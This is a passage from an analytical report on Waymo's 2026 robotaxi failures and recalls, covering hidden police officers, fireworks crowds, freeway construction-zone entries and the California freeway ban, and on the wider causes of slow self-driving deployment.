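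A rare road condition restricted where and when Waymo could operate. Among the failures on city streets, this one best supports the common argument, although the restriction was narrow. A company that loses some rides during storms can still add cars and cities. The restriction took effect within hours, long before the engineering problem was solved, because narrowing the operating conditions requires only a forecast and a map.

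### An officer hidden by traffic

Police officers and road workers sometimes direct traffic by hand, and their signals override the traffic lights. Waymo filed a recall in November 2026 to improve how its cars respond to these signals. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* briefly describes the collision that led to the recall. A Waymo car followed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily hid the officer from the car.

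The most detailed version comes from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a post on a car-enthusiast site that summarizes the filing for recall 26E087. On May 8, 2026, a Waymo car stopped when an officer signaled it to. Cross traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* probably describes the same event, but the match isn't certain because the published version omits the day of the month. In that report, a Waymo car in Austin stopped where officers were directing traffic, proceeded after the cross traffic cleared, and collided with a passenger car. The report gives a speed of 8 miles an hour and lists no injuries.

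If these accounts are right, the car recognized the officer's signal correctly but then failed to treat it as if it still applied. A human driver knows that an order to wait doesn't expire when a truck passes in front of the person who gave it. Software can also store the instruction until the officer cancels it or leaves, but developers have to build that in and decide how long an instruction should last.

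Waymo had foreseen hand signals in general. It uses the example of an officer directing traffic at a crash to explain why its cars have a vision-language model. The missing detail was the interruption, which a simulator can add by sending a truck between the car and the officer. Such a test would normally need a convincing model of how an officer gestures, but a crude one would be enough for this fault because the car had already interpreted the gesture correctly.

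In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan takes the case as a sign of a deeper problem. He argues that driving is a social activity where people constantly make up temporary rules with a wave or a nod, and that this was always going to be the hard part for robotaxis. He asks what a car should do if it loses sight of the person directing traffic, if that person isn't really an officer, or if the officer sends it toward a freeway where it isn't allowed to drive. He thinks the cars will have to encounter such situations and solve them one at a time.

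Hogan is probably right that social situations are difficult, because people can improvise in an enormous number of ways and simulated people improvise badly. But his own questions weaken the conclusion that cars have to encounter each situation first, since he wrote them at a desk. Although the first may have come from the recall, the others required only some thought about how police direct traffic, and a developer could quickly turn all three into simulated tests.

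Waymo began sending out the update in mid-September, according to AutoSpies, and finished on November 6, about six months after the crash. The first school bus fix took 56 days, less than a third as long. Waymo knew about the crash from the day it happened, so the delay can't have come from waiting for the fault to appear. It could have come from gathering recordings of officers at work, from the engineering, or from discussions with NHTSA about how the cars ought to behave. The delay would support the common argument only if it came from gathering the recordings.

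Nothing in these accounts suggests that the fault reduced Waymo's service on city streets while the company worked on the update. The recall became public on the same day as another for cars driving into closed freeway lanes, which did involve a halt in service. Waymo told Engadget, in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, that both recalls were "standard steps" as it expands into more complex driving.

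### Crowds and fireworks on the Fourth of July

More than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for the fireworks on July 4, 2026. When they tried to go home, Waymo cars blocked intersections and left some people stuck behind them for over three hours, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*, which draws on New York Times reporting. At least two cars drove over exploding fireworks. One caught fire, and a passenger in one of the cars said it smelled of burning before it stalled at the next intersection.

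The date, place and crowd for the fireworks display were predictable a year ahead. Waymo could have simulated crowded streets, closed roads and heavy demand, although it would have needed many of its own cars in the same simulation, as with the blackout. Without any simulation, it could also have kept its cars away from the display for the evening, much as taxi drivers avoid streets they expect to be jammed.

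The fireworks on the road are a better candidate for an unimagined condition. Someone listing the hazards of Independence Day might think of rockets in the street but not ask whether the car can tell a lit firework from a piece of litter. Most objects of that size are harmless, and a car that stopped for all of them would be a nuisance. A developer can stage this on a test track, with some damage to the car's paint. A generative simulator can also produce such a scene from a prompt, though the simulated lidar data for the sparks may not be realistic.

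Entrepreneur's account doesn't establish why the cars blocked the intersections. They may have been unable to find a path through the crowd, waiting for remote agents, or stuck in the same traffic as everyone else. The cause matters because a shortage of agents would make this the same kind of failure as the blackout, while an inability to move among pedestrians would be a limit of the driving software.

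### NHTSA's letter on emergency scenes

Four days later, Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to every developer of driverless systems. NHTSA (2026) had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison told developers to immediately put their resources into fixing this and said his staff would meet them by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

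Morrison also rejected an excuse in advance, writing that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". He said a car that can't detect and respond to them has a "functional insufficiency", a term from ISO 21448, the standard on shortcomings of design. He was telling companies to treat these failures as a defect in the product.

Morrison's criticism carries some weight because his agency, NHTSA, is friendly to the industry. *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the press release that accompanied his letter, also lists the rules NHTSA is relaxing for driverless cars and its plans for the first performance standards for them. But Morrison gave no count of incidents and no rate per mile. He also grouped events that may have different causes, as the school bus cases did. A car that blocks an ambulance because it is waiting for a remote agent needs a different fix from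 one that fails to notice a flare.

How rare emergency scenes seem depends on how many miles a driver or fleet covers. If a car meets one every 50,000 miles, a person who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet one every five years and might well call it unusual. A fleet that drives five million miles a week would meet 100 a week. For an operator of that size, Morrison is right, and the number will rise as the fleet grows.

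Companies and journalists use "edge case" in at least two other ways. Entrepreneur defines it as a situation so unusual that nobody thought to program the car for it. By that definition Morrison is right again, since flares, cones and flashing lights are designed to be noticed, and every learner driver has to know what they mean. But Koopman defines it as a situation that the training data under-represents. Emergency scenes are scarce in ordinary driving data and vary a great deal, so they could be edge cases in his sense even if a large fleet meets them often.

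A developer could reasonably say that its cars handle most emergency scenes and fail in unusual variations. The exact arrangement of hoses, vehicles, smoke and people may be new each time. Although the May crash happened at a fairly common kind of intersection, it occurred only because a vehicle hid the officer at the wrong moment. But failures in unusual variations would be a reason to test more of them, and simulators are good at producing variations once developers have built the basic elements.

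The problem extends beyond Waymo. Morrison addressed the whole industry, and Zoox has also had a recall involving smoke, which he lists as a sign of an emergency. Smoke is foreseeable, but it is harder to simulate than an officer behind a truck because it scatters light and laser pulses. A simulated cloud with the wrong density could make a car look more or less capable than it is on the road.

### The failures side by side

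The broad conditions behind these failures were all foreseeable, since each appears in a traffic code, a driver's manual or a calendar. The surprises were in the details, such as an old courtesy rule that interacted badly with a new prediction method, or a queue of cars waiting for the same few people. Waymo gave a similar explanation for one of its construction-zone recalls. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars wrongly prioritized avoiding other hazards.

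This sample is biased. Officials in Austin know about the school bus violations because every bus has cameras and a law defines the offense. No similar system records how cars respond to dogs on cable leashes. A car that behaves oddly in a situation without an established name may cause no crash, break no law and lead to no recall, so public records will tend to under-count the failures that would best support the common argument. Hindsight also makes almost any condition look foreseeable. The table therefore shows what caused the failures that regulators and reporters noticed, which are also the ones most likely to restrict a company's service.

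| Failure | Was the condition foreseen? | Could simulation have exposed it? | Cause | Cost in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, fall 2025 | Yes, in every state's law | Yes, with a long enough test | Regression from the August 2025 release | Very little; Waymo refused to pause |
| School bus in Atlanta, September 2025 | Yes | Yes, by showing the bus from the side | Lights and stop sign out of view, according to Waymo | Very little, but a federal investigation |
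| School bus in Austin, January 12, 2026 | Yes | Only by testing the remote agents too | An agent's wrong answer | Very little |
| San Francisco blackout, December 2025 | Yes, including the rule for dark signals | Only with the whole fleet and its agents | Backlog of requests for confirmation | Service suspended until the next day |
| San Antonio flood, April 2026 | Yes; Waymo had simulated a flooded cul-de-sac | Probably, if the simulated water was accurate | Car slowed for the water but did not stop | No driving where and when flood risk was high on faster roads |
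| Hidden officer, May 2026 | Hand signals yes, the interruption perhaps not | Yes, by blocking the car's view | Car moved off after losing sight of the officer | One low-speed crash; no known restriction |
| Fourth of July, 2026 | The crowd yes, lit fireworks on the road perhaps not | Partly, with many cars in one simulation | Not established | Blocked streets for hours and one car on fire |

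## Freeway construction zones from first failure to ban

Waymo kept most of its service on city streets running through the school bus violations, the blackout and the flood. But in 2026, freeway construction zones twice led the company to stop driverless freeway rides in every city where it offered them.

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, starting with early-access riders. It had worked out freeway protocols with police and state safety agencies. Jacobs writes in *Waymo expands robotaxi service to freeways across San Francisco, LA, and Phoenix* that freeways have no pedestrians or complex intersections, but higher speeds leave a car less time to decide. Waymo added freeway rides in Miami in May 2026 and in Austin in September, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction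 zone incidents*.

### Thirteen entries in April and May

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a sign closing a freeway ramp and into a construction zone. Five more did the same on April 19. In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo wrote that the cars had not recognized the signs and that the construction zones were "pre-planned." A company safety committee began reviewing the events on April 20 and restricted freeway driving while Waymo improved how it learned of and responded to closures. The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) reports that this restriction covered only Phoenix.

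On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones closing off an adjacent lane and into active construction. A passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News about a ride that month (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Slade saw construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and then the car sped up. It eventually left the freeway for a residential neighborhood. Waymo suspended all freeway rides on May 19.

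None of the 13 cars hit anything or hurt anyone, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*, so the problem did not appear in the crash statistics. *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* reports that NHTSA's data at the time of the recall showed four Waymo incidents on or near Phoenix freeways, none in a construction zone.

The 13 entries may represent only a few different problems, since 12 of them happened on two days. If all five cars on April 19 passed the same sign, then five cars in a row made the same mistake at one ramp because they were running the same software. Waymo hasn't published how many separate work zones were involved.

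### The two stated causes

Waymo attributed the May entries to the system failing to recognize the construction zone, putting too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The report doesn't give the number of cars, out of seven, that each cause explains. Waymo left the form's separate field for the cause blank.

A simplified example shows how the two causes can combine. Suppose the software gives each possible path a penalty and picks the path with the lowest. Staying behind a truck that is braking hard carries a penalty of 10. Driving through a gap in the cones carries a penalty of 12 if the lane beyond is closed and none if it is open. A car that is certain the lane is closed stays behind the truck. A car that is only 60 percent sure expects a penalty of 0.6 × 12 = 7.2, so it takes the gap. In general, it enters when

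p × C < H

where p is the probability the car gives to the lane being closed, C is the penalty for entering a closed lane and H is the penalty for the other hazard.

If engineers raise C from 12 to 40, the car enters only when p is below 25 percent, instead of 83 percent. That is a big improvement, but a car that estimates a low p at a real closure will still drive in. Raising C much further would make the car treat a stray cone as a closed lane, and it might brake hard or swerve at freeway speed. These numbers are only an illustration, because Waymo has not published how its software makes such choices.

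### The June fix and the staged return

Waymo decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 fifth-generation systems capable of driverless freeway driving. It reported the recall, number 26E035, on June 12, according to an acknowledgment letter from NHTSA (2026). NHTSA published a version of the report dated June 17 that describes the remedy only in general terms and as still to come. An amended version dated July 2 says Waymo began installing new software on June 16 and finished by June 29.

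The new software was better at recognizing freeway construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned work. It gave remote agents more ways to help cars that entered a construction zone anyway, which suggests that it expected some cars to keep doing so.

The dates of the return seem to conflict. According to the amended report, Waymo "began to resume freeway operations" on June 25. But Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that public rides resumed in Phoenix on July 29, and SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reports that the Bay Area and Los Angeles were expected to follow within days, around the start of August. Driverless cars probably returned to freeways in late June without public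 passengers, as in Waymo's usual staged launches, but this is an inference because the report does not define "freeway operations". Riders also had to join an interest list, so freeway trips probably increased gradually.

### Eleven more entries and a police traffic break

The cars soon entered closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, based on the documents for the second freeway recall. The first eight presumably include the three cars that drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5.

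The November 9 entries came after Waymo narrowed its freeway operating conditions on November 6. Lane closures are harder for a fleet to avoid than floods because crews can set them up at short notice.

The incident that drew the most public attention involved a traffic break rather than cones. On November 6, the California Highway Patrol was running the break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Hogan explains that in a traffic break, patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, usually to clear the road ahead. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that officers were holding traffic back so that debris could be removed. A driverless Waymo sped past the stopped traffic and tried to get around the officers. It went briefly onto the shoulder, and several officers had to block it with their cruisers.

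The June software had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but in its report Waymo describes this improvement only for a car that detects it may be in a construction zone. A traffic break can also happen on a freeway with no construction, so the improvement may not have applied on Interstate 280, though Waymo hasn't said so.

### California's order and the second recall

On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. Waymo could keep driving on surface streets because rules the DMV had adopted in April let it restrict part of a company's operations. The DMV noted that the November incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective measures.

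To have the order lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating conditions, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV has given no timeline for its review.

Waymo stopped public freeway rides in its other markets the same day, according to a spokesperson in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). The company continued freeway testing with trained specialists behind the wheel. The order and the national pause became public on November 17.

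Two days later, Waymo filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 systems, apparently its whole fleet. The June recall covered only fifth-generation systems, but this one also includes the sixth generation, so Waymo evidently thinks its newer system could have the fault too. On November 30, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a permanent fix and keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

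The June fix may still have helped. In April and May, the fleet had 13 entries in 38 days while driving about 3.9 million miles a week. In October and November, it had 11 in 40 days while driving perhaps 5 to 6 million miles a week. That is roughly 40 percent fewer entries per mile. But the comparison is weak, because Waymo hasn't published how many miles were on freeways, and a few closures that each had several entries could account for the whole difference.

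### What simulation could have shown

None of the 24 cars that entered closed lanes or ramps in 2026 hit anything, so a simulator that scored only collisions would have passed all of them. A useful test has to count entering a closed lane or ramp as a failure.

The ramp closures in Phoenix were easy to anticipate, since any list of freeway hazards would include a closed ramp. A developer could put a closure sign at every ramp on its simulated map and vary the light, the angle and the traffic. The simulator would have to produce realistic camera images, because the cars had failed to recognize the signs. Waymo could also have reduced the danger without simulation by checking road agencies' schedules of planned work.

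The May entries probably required a combination of conditions. If another hazard pushed the cars toward the cones, the cars might have passed separate tests of the cones and the hazard. Simulators are well suited to testing such combinations. Pairing 50 cone layouts with 40 other hazards gives 2,000 tests, which a computer can easily run. Dash2Sim has since shown that ordinary dashcam videos can supply the layouts.

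Before the cars returned, Waymo could have rerun the May scenes with the new software. A pass would show that the software now handled those scenes, but would be much weaker evidence about other closures. A better test would use layouts that the engineers had not seen while writing the fix.

Such a test would need to be large. In the fall, the fleet entered closed freeway lanes about twice a week. If it passed 1,000 such lanes a week (a made-up figure), it entered 0.2 percent of them. By the rule of 3/F, a developer would need about 1,500 independent layouts without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the rate was lower than that. Running 1,500 variations of the same seven scenes would not be enough, because they would not be independent.

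A traffic break is harder to find by chance in simulation, because simulated drivers that imitate ordinary traffic will almost never weave across a freeway to hold everyone back. But an engineer who knows about the practice could easily script it. Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks before moving to California, and simply slowed down and stayed behind the police when first encountering one. Waymo is based in California and had consulted the police about freeways, so someone there very likely knew about traffic breaks. Waymo may have left the situation untested, or tested it and got the wrong answer, but no public document shows which.

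### Why the fix did not hold

Waymo says it simulated and tested the June fix before riders returned. It has not published the results or explained why the entries resumed, so any explanation is inference.

The tests may have been too similar to the April and May failures. They may also have produced false passes, for example because simulated cones were easier to recognize than real ones at night. Waymo's operational changes were designed for planned work, so they would have helped less with unannounced closures.

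The timing suggests other explanations. Waymo's count of the new entries starts on October 1, about 14 weeks after freeway operations resumed. If there really were none before then, the fix may have worked at first, or too few cars may have been using freeways to expose its limits. Waymo then added Austin in September and was probably admitting more riders from its interest list. A later software update could also have introduced a regression.

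Waymo could narrow this down by recreating the fall closures in the June version of its simulator and running the June software through them. If the simulated cars drove into the closed lanes, the June tests had simply left those layouts out.

### The cost in service

Phoenix had no public freeway rides for 71 days after the first suspension. By November 30, the second had lasted 19 days. The two total 90 days, nearly a quarter of the time since public freeway rides began.

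| Period in 2026 | Days | State of freeway service |
|---|---|---|
| May 19 to June 16 | 28 | Suspended while Waymo prepared new software |
| June 16 to June 25 | 9 | Suspended while Waymo installed it |
| June 25 to July 29 | 34 | Freeway operations resuming, probably without public riders |
| July 29 to November 11 | 105 | Public rides available, first in Phoenix |
| November 11 to November 30 | 19 | Suspended, with no end date |

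Waymo began returning its cars to freeways 37 days into the first delay. The search for a fix took at most those 37 days, and Waymo spent the rest, nearly half of the delay, returning the cars cautiously.

The first pause affected four markets, and the second affected five: the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gives a total of 13 operating areas, while *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) gives 15. The difference may come from how each article counts neighboring cities.

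Waymo continued service on surface streets throughout and was still giving more than half a million rides a week in November. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that losing freeways could change the length of rides and their cost compared with Uber or Lyft. This probably matters most on long trips, such as between San Francisco and San Jose. Waymo hasn't said how many of its rides used freeways, so outsiders can't calculate how many it lost.

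None of the 24 entries led to a collision, which is reassuring, but 24 is too few to show that the behavior was safe. Even if one entry in nine led to a collision, there would be about a 6 percent chance of seeing none in 24. Entries into the same closure on the same night are also weaker evidence than independent ones would be.

### A known hazard or unseen variants

TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* argues that construction zones are a daily feature of American freeways, and that a service unable to detect them reliably was not ready for freeways. If so, Waymo hadn't solved a known problem, and premise 3, that the remaining faults lie mostly in rare situations, would be false for the most damaging failure in Waymo's service so far.

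Hogan thinks the cars handle normal roads very well but struggle with unexpected situations. Waymo described the second recall similarly, saying its cars may enter closed lanes in unusual circumstances, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times. On this reading, construction zones have a great many layouts, and the June fix worked on the ones Waymo had seen. The case would then support the common argument fairly well, since only more freeway driving revealed the other layouts.

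The documents suggest the hazard was known, most clearly in April, when the cars passed signs for planned closures. By the time riders returned in July, Waymo had 13 recorded entries into construction zones to learn from and had named those zones as the defect. The DMV based its order on recurring entries and did not describe the zones as unusual.

The evidence is less clear for the fall. Construction zones vary a great deal, and new variants could explain why a fix that seemed to work in July had failed by October. But Waymo has not said what was unusual about the 11 closures, so there is little reason to prefer its description to the simpler explanation that the fix was incomplete.

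## Separating rare conditions from other causes of slow deployment

Waymo stopped driving on freeways twice in 2026 because of construction zones. To tell whether conditions like these have slowed self-driving cars in general, we need to know when deployment was slow, how slow it was, and what else was holding it back at the time.

### The forecasts of 2015 to 2020

Deployment has been much slower than the industry promised. Rinehart (2024) lists many of the promises in *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While*. General Motors said it would mass-produce cars without steering wheels or pedals by 2019, and Ford said it would by 2021. Baidu, Toyota and Honda named 2020 as the year for self-driving cars. Lyft's president predicted that most of its rides would be in autonomous cars within five years.

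In 2019 Musk said Tesla would make a car with no steering wheel or pedals in "probably two years". The first one, a two-seater called the Cybercab, came off the production line about seven years later, in February 2026, according to International Business Times' *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab* (2026).

These companies had little in common except that none had a car that could drive safely without a person, which helps to narrow down the cause. GM, Ford and Toyota already had factories, and investors had put at least $160 billion into the technology by late 2022. Baidu worked under Chinese rules, so American permits can't have caused its delay.

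A self-driving car can fail without ever meeting a rare situation. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that Uber's software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, which people do every day. At least some of the early delay in deployment came from common situations that the cars could not yet handle.

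The three specialists interviewed in Ziegler (2023), *When Will Cars Be Fully Self-Driving*, blamed a mixture of causes. Juergen Reers, of the consulting firm Accenture, said AI could not cover all edge cases because it can't reason. He also called cost a key challenge, but did not see regulation as one for the moment. Raj Rajkumar, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said robotaxi companies had started in places with very little rain or snow because it was unclear whether the sensors could pick out objects in bad weather.

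### Waymo's growth since 2020

Before the pandemic, Waymo gave 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week around Phoenix, and 5 to 10 percent of them, or 50 to 200 a week, had nobody at the wheel, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Opens Driverless Robo-Taxi Service to the Public in Phoenix* (2020). BNN Bloomberg (2020) reported that when Waymo opened the driverless service to the public in October 2020, it covered about 50 square miles, half the area Waymo had served with safety drivers.

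Most later figures come from Waymo's own announcements, either directly or through the press. Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through U.S. manufacturing* (2025) and *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) give two points in the table. Others come from the research firm Sacra (2026) and from The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, a reprint of a New York Times article. The Machine Herald (2026), a site with AI-written articles, reports two milestones and cites TechCrunch.

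| When | Rides a week | Cars | Metro areas | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 50 to 200 driverless | over 300 by October | 1 | Claims Journal, BNN Bloomberg |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | not given | not given | The Machine Herald |
| May 2025 | over 250,000 | over 1,500 | 4 | Waymo |
| December 2025 | 450,000 | not given | not given | Sacra |
| February 2026 | over 400,000 | not given | 6 | Waymo |
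| March 2026 | 500,000 | not given | 10 | The Machine Herald |
| August 2026 | about 500,000 | nearly 4,000 | 15 | The Star |
| November 2026 | over 500,000 | about 4,000 | 14 | Sacra |

The number of metro areas seems to fall at the end only because the sources count them differently.

In California, driverless taxis carried passengers for less than half a million miles a month until mid-2024, but nearly five million a month by September 2025, according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*. If cars got stuck at 95 to 99 percent, and that limited deployment, we would expect quick early growth and then a plateau instead.

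Growth slowed in 2026. Waymo's weekly rides had doubled in the 11 months to March. At that pace, they would have reached about 830,000 by the end of November, but Waymo was still reporting a little over 500,000. The real number may be higher, because Waymo tends to announce round thresholds. California's records are more exact. Hubbard calculates that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September, a record. That was 50 percent more than a year earlier, but only 8 percent more than the previous peak in April.

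Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Bloomberg that the company aimed to pass one million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. In early December of that year, it was providing about half that many.

One reason is that Waymo has about half the cars it expected. UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* (2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that Waymo expected 8,000 cars by the end of 2026. At the current fleet's average of about 125 rides per car each week, 8,000 cars would provide about one million rides a week.

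But Waymo was also getting less out of the cars it had. In May 2025, its cars averaged about 167 rides each. In California, its cars drove 18 percent more miles in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while rides fell by 3 percent. Miles with no ride assigned rose by half. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, that cars may have been preparing for new areas, or that the freeway pause may have left them badly spread out. In any of these cases, a shortage of cars did not limit rides in California that summer.

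The California figures also allow a rough estimate of how much the first freeway pause reduced ridership. Weekly rides fell 13 percent, from 330,400 at the April peak to about 288,000 in July and August. Some of that drop was probably seasonal, because Waymo gave more rides in June, when it offered no freeway rides (about 315,000 a week), than in August, when freeway rides were coming back.

### Permits

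California requires two approvals for a paid driverless service. The DMV decides where the cars may drive, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may charge for rides. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates of all four of Waymo's applications to it.

| What Waymo asked for | Filed | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paid driverless service, in and near San Francisco | December 12, 2022 | August 10, 2023 | 241 |
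| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 42 |
| More of the Peninsula, and San José | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 |
| Much more of the state, and a new vehicle, the Ojai | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 198 |

During the last of these reviews, permits clearly limited the service. The DMV had approved the larger area on November 21, 2025, so the cars could legally drive there almost nine months before Waymo could charge for rides. Waymo had planned to take its first San Diego riders in mid-2026, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). In July, Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California* (2026) described the pending decision as slowing Waymo's expansion. Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (2026) reports that service in San Diego began on September 1.

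The commission wasn't responsible for all of the wait, since Waymo took 68 days after the DMV's approval to file its application. Waymo also told reporters that it would not charge for rides in the Ojai until it was satisfied with its own trials of the vehicle, according to Infobae's *El vacío regulatorio que te permite viajar gratis en Waymo* (2026).

Permits do not explain the slow deployment before 2023 well. Waymo opened in Phoenix in October 2020 but did not ask California for permission to charge for driverless rides until more than two years later. Most other states let companies start with little supervision, as Infobae notes, and Waymo did not expand quickly into those states either.

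Public opposition has had less effect than permits. San Diego's transit agency and its taxicab committee both protested the 2026 application. The agency feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolleys, and it wanted local governments to have a say. The commission's staff rejected both protests because they raised policy questions that the commission had already settled. A complaint by a union of ride-hailing drivers had more effect. It led the commission to ask how Waymo keeps unaccompanied minors out of its cars, one of two questions that came up late in the review. Opposition alone seems never to have kept Waymo out of a place where it had permission to operate.

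### Factories, money and launch work

Manufacturing has limited deployment mainly for trucks. In August 2026, Aurora, which runs driverless freight routes in the southern United States, planned to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year, according to 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026). But late parts and quality checks at its partners' factories slowed assembly, according to finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026). By early December it had built just over 20 and expected to add 20 a week, according to *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026), which would bring the total to roughly 100 by the end of the year.

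Waymo's supply of cars is harder to judge. It received its last Jaguar in early 2025, when it had more than 1,500 cars in service and planned to equip over 2,000 more through 2026. That makes a little over 3,500 Jaguars, so a fleet much larger than today's would need newer models such as the Ojai. A delay in introducing the Ojai would slow the fleet's growth, but Waymo has not explained why it has about 4,000 cars instead of 8,000.

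Several companies ended their self-driving programs for financial reasons. Uber gave up its self-driving unit in 2020, and Lyft closed its own in 2021. Ford and Volkswagen shut down their joint company, Argo AI, in October 2022 as costs soared. Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, told analysts that developing autonomous vehicles would be "a very long road". So investors left partly because the technology was late, which means money was not a wholly separate cause.

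Waymo is not short of money. It raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in September. Aurora has less money. It used $225 million of cash in the second quarter and had almost $1.2 billion left, enough for about five more quarters at that rate. If its factories take much longer to speed up, a lack of money could become the limit on its deployment.

Vehicle cost affects profit and may explain why some companies grow cautiously, but there seems to be no documented case of cost alone stopping the launch of a car that was ready to drive without a person. Hardware is also getting cheaper. Aurora expects its second-generation hardware to cost less than half as much as the first, and Tesla sells the Cybercab for $29,990.

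Each new city needs maps, tests and a place to charge and clean the cars. This work seems to have become faster. Waymo grew from six metro areas in February 2026 to about 15 in August. Franklin Trujillo, who runs its expansion into new cities, told the New York Times that software developed in one city increasingly works in the next without retraining. In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In 2025, Waymo said cars for its Phoenix fleet could pick up passengers less than 30 minutes after leaving the factory.

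Depots and charging may become a problem for a fleet of 20,000. The closest example so far was on the Fourth of July in San Francisco, when several Waymo cars ran out of battery in gridlock and tow trucks could not reach them. This disrupted service for an evening but did not delay a launch.

### Waabi, Aurora, Tesla and Baidu

If simulation can replace most road testing, a company that began with simulation should reach driverless service sooner. Waabi comes closest to testing this. Raquel Urtasun founded it in 2021, and its trucks have driven on Texas highways with safety drivers since 2023. It planned to run them without drivers by the end of 2025. The target is now the first quarter of 2027, according to Observer's *How Waabi’s Raquel Urtasun Is Building One A.I. Brain to Drive Trucks* (2026).

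Urtasun blames the delay on the truck. Waabi wants a vehicle that the manufacturer has designed and fully validated for driving without a person, and Volvo has not finished validating it. Waabi's chief operating officer gives the same explanation in *Waabi COO says company’s autonomous trucks are ready for deployment* (Nichols, 2026). Waabi's trucks carry freight for customers, but Volvo (2026) says an observer still sits in the driver's seat. In December Waabi announced cement deliveries from Dallas to a data center site in West Texas, but those trucks were not yet driverless, according to *Автономные грузовики Waabi уже выполняют перевозки цемента из Далласа* (2026).

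If Waabi keeps to the new date, it will have taken about six years from its founding to its first driverless service. Google's project, which became Waymo, took 11 years, from 2009 to the public opening in 2020. This comparison favors simulation, because Waabi could build on more than a decade of other people's work, and Urtasun had already led Uber's self-driving research. Simulation may have shortened the road phase but has not removed it, since Waabi's trucks will have spent almost four years on the road under supervision by 2027.

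Outsiders can't yet check whether Volvo is causing the delay, and Waabi has an obvious interest in saying so. The best test will come when Volvo finishes its work on the truck. If Waabi takes the observers out within weeks, the truck was probably the cause of the delay, but if Waabi needs another year of supervised driving, its software wasn't ready.

Aurora already runs trucks with nobody aboard, so waiting for the manufacturer was not the only option. Urtasun considers it unsafe to retrofit a truck with a system that has not been fully validated. Aurora has limited itself to the Sunbelt, where snow is rare, and is expanding route by route. A fixed route lets a company learn one set of roads thoroughly and avoid many rare conditions. Aurora also faced a regulatory obstacle, because US rules require warning triangles to be put out when a truck stops. With nobody aboard to do that, Aurora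 needed a federal exemption to use flashing lights on the cab instead.

Tesla relied on its customers' driving for data, and by March 2026 they had driven the 10 billion miles that Musk had said were necessary. Yet in August it had only 42 robotaxis in Texas, compared with 577 for Waymo, according to The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems*. Safety monitors in Tesla's cars sometimes had to take the wheel because the car could not merge back into traffic. Merging is an ordinary part of driving, so Tesla had not solved even all the common problems, despite having that much data.

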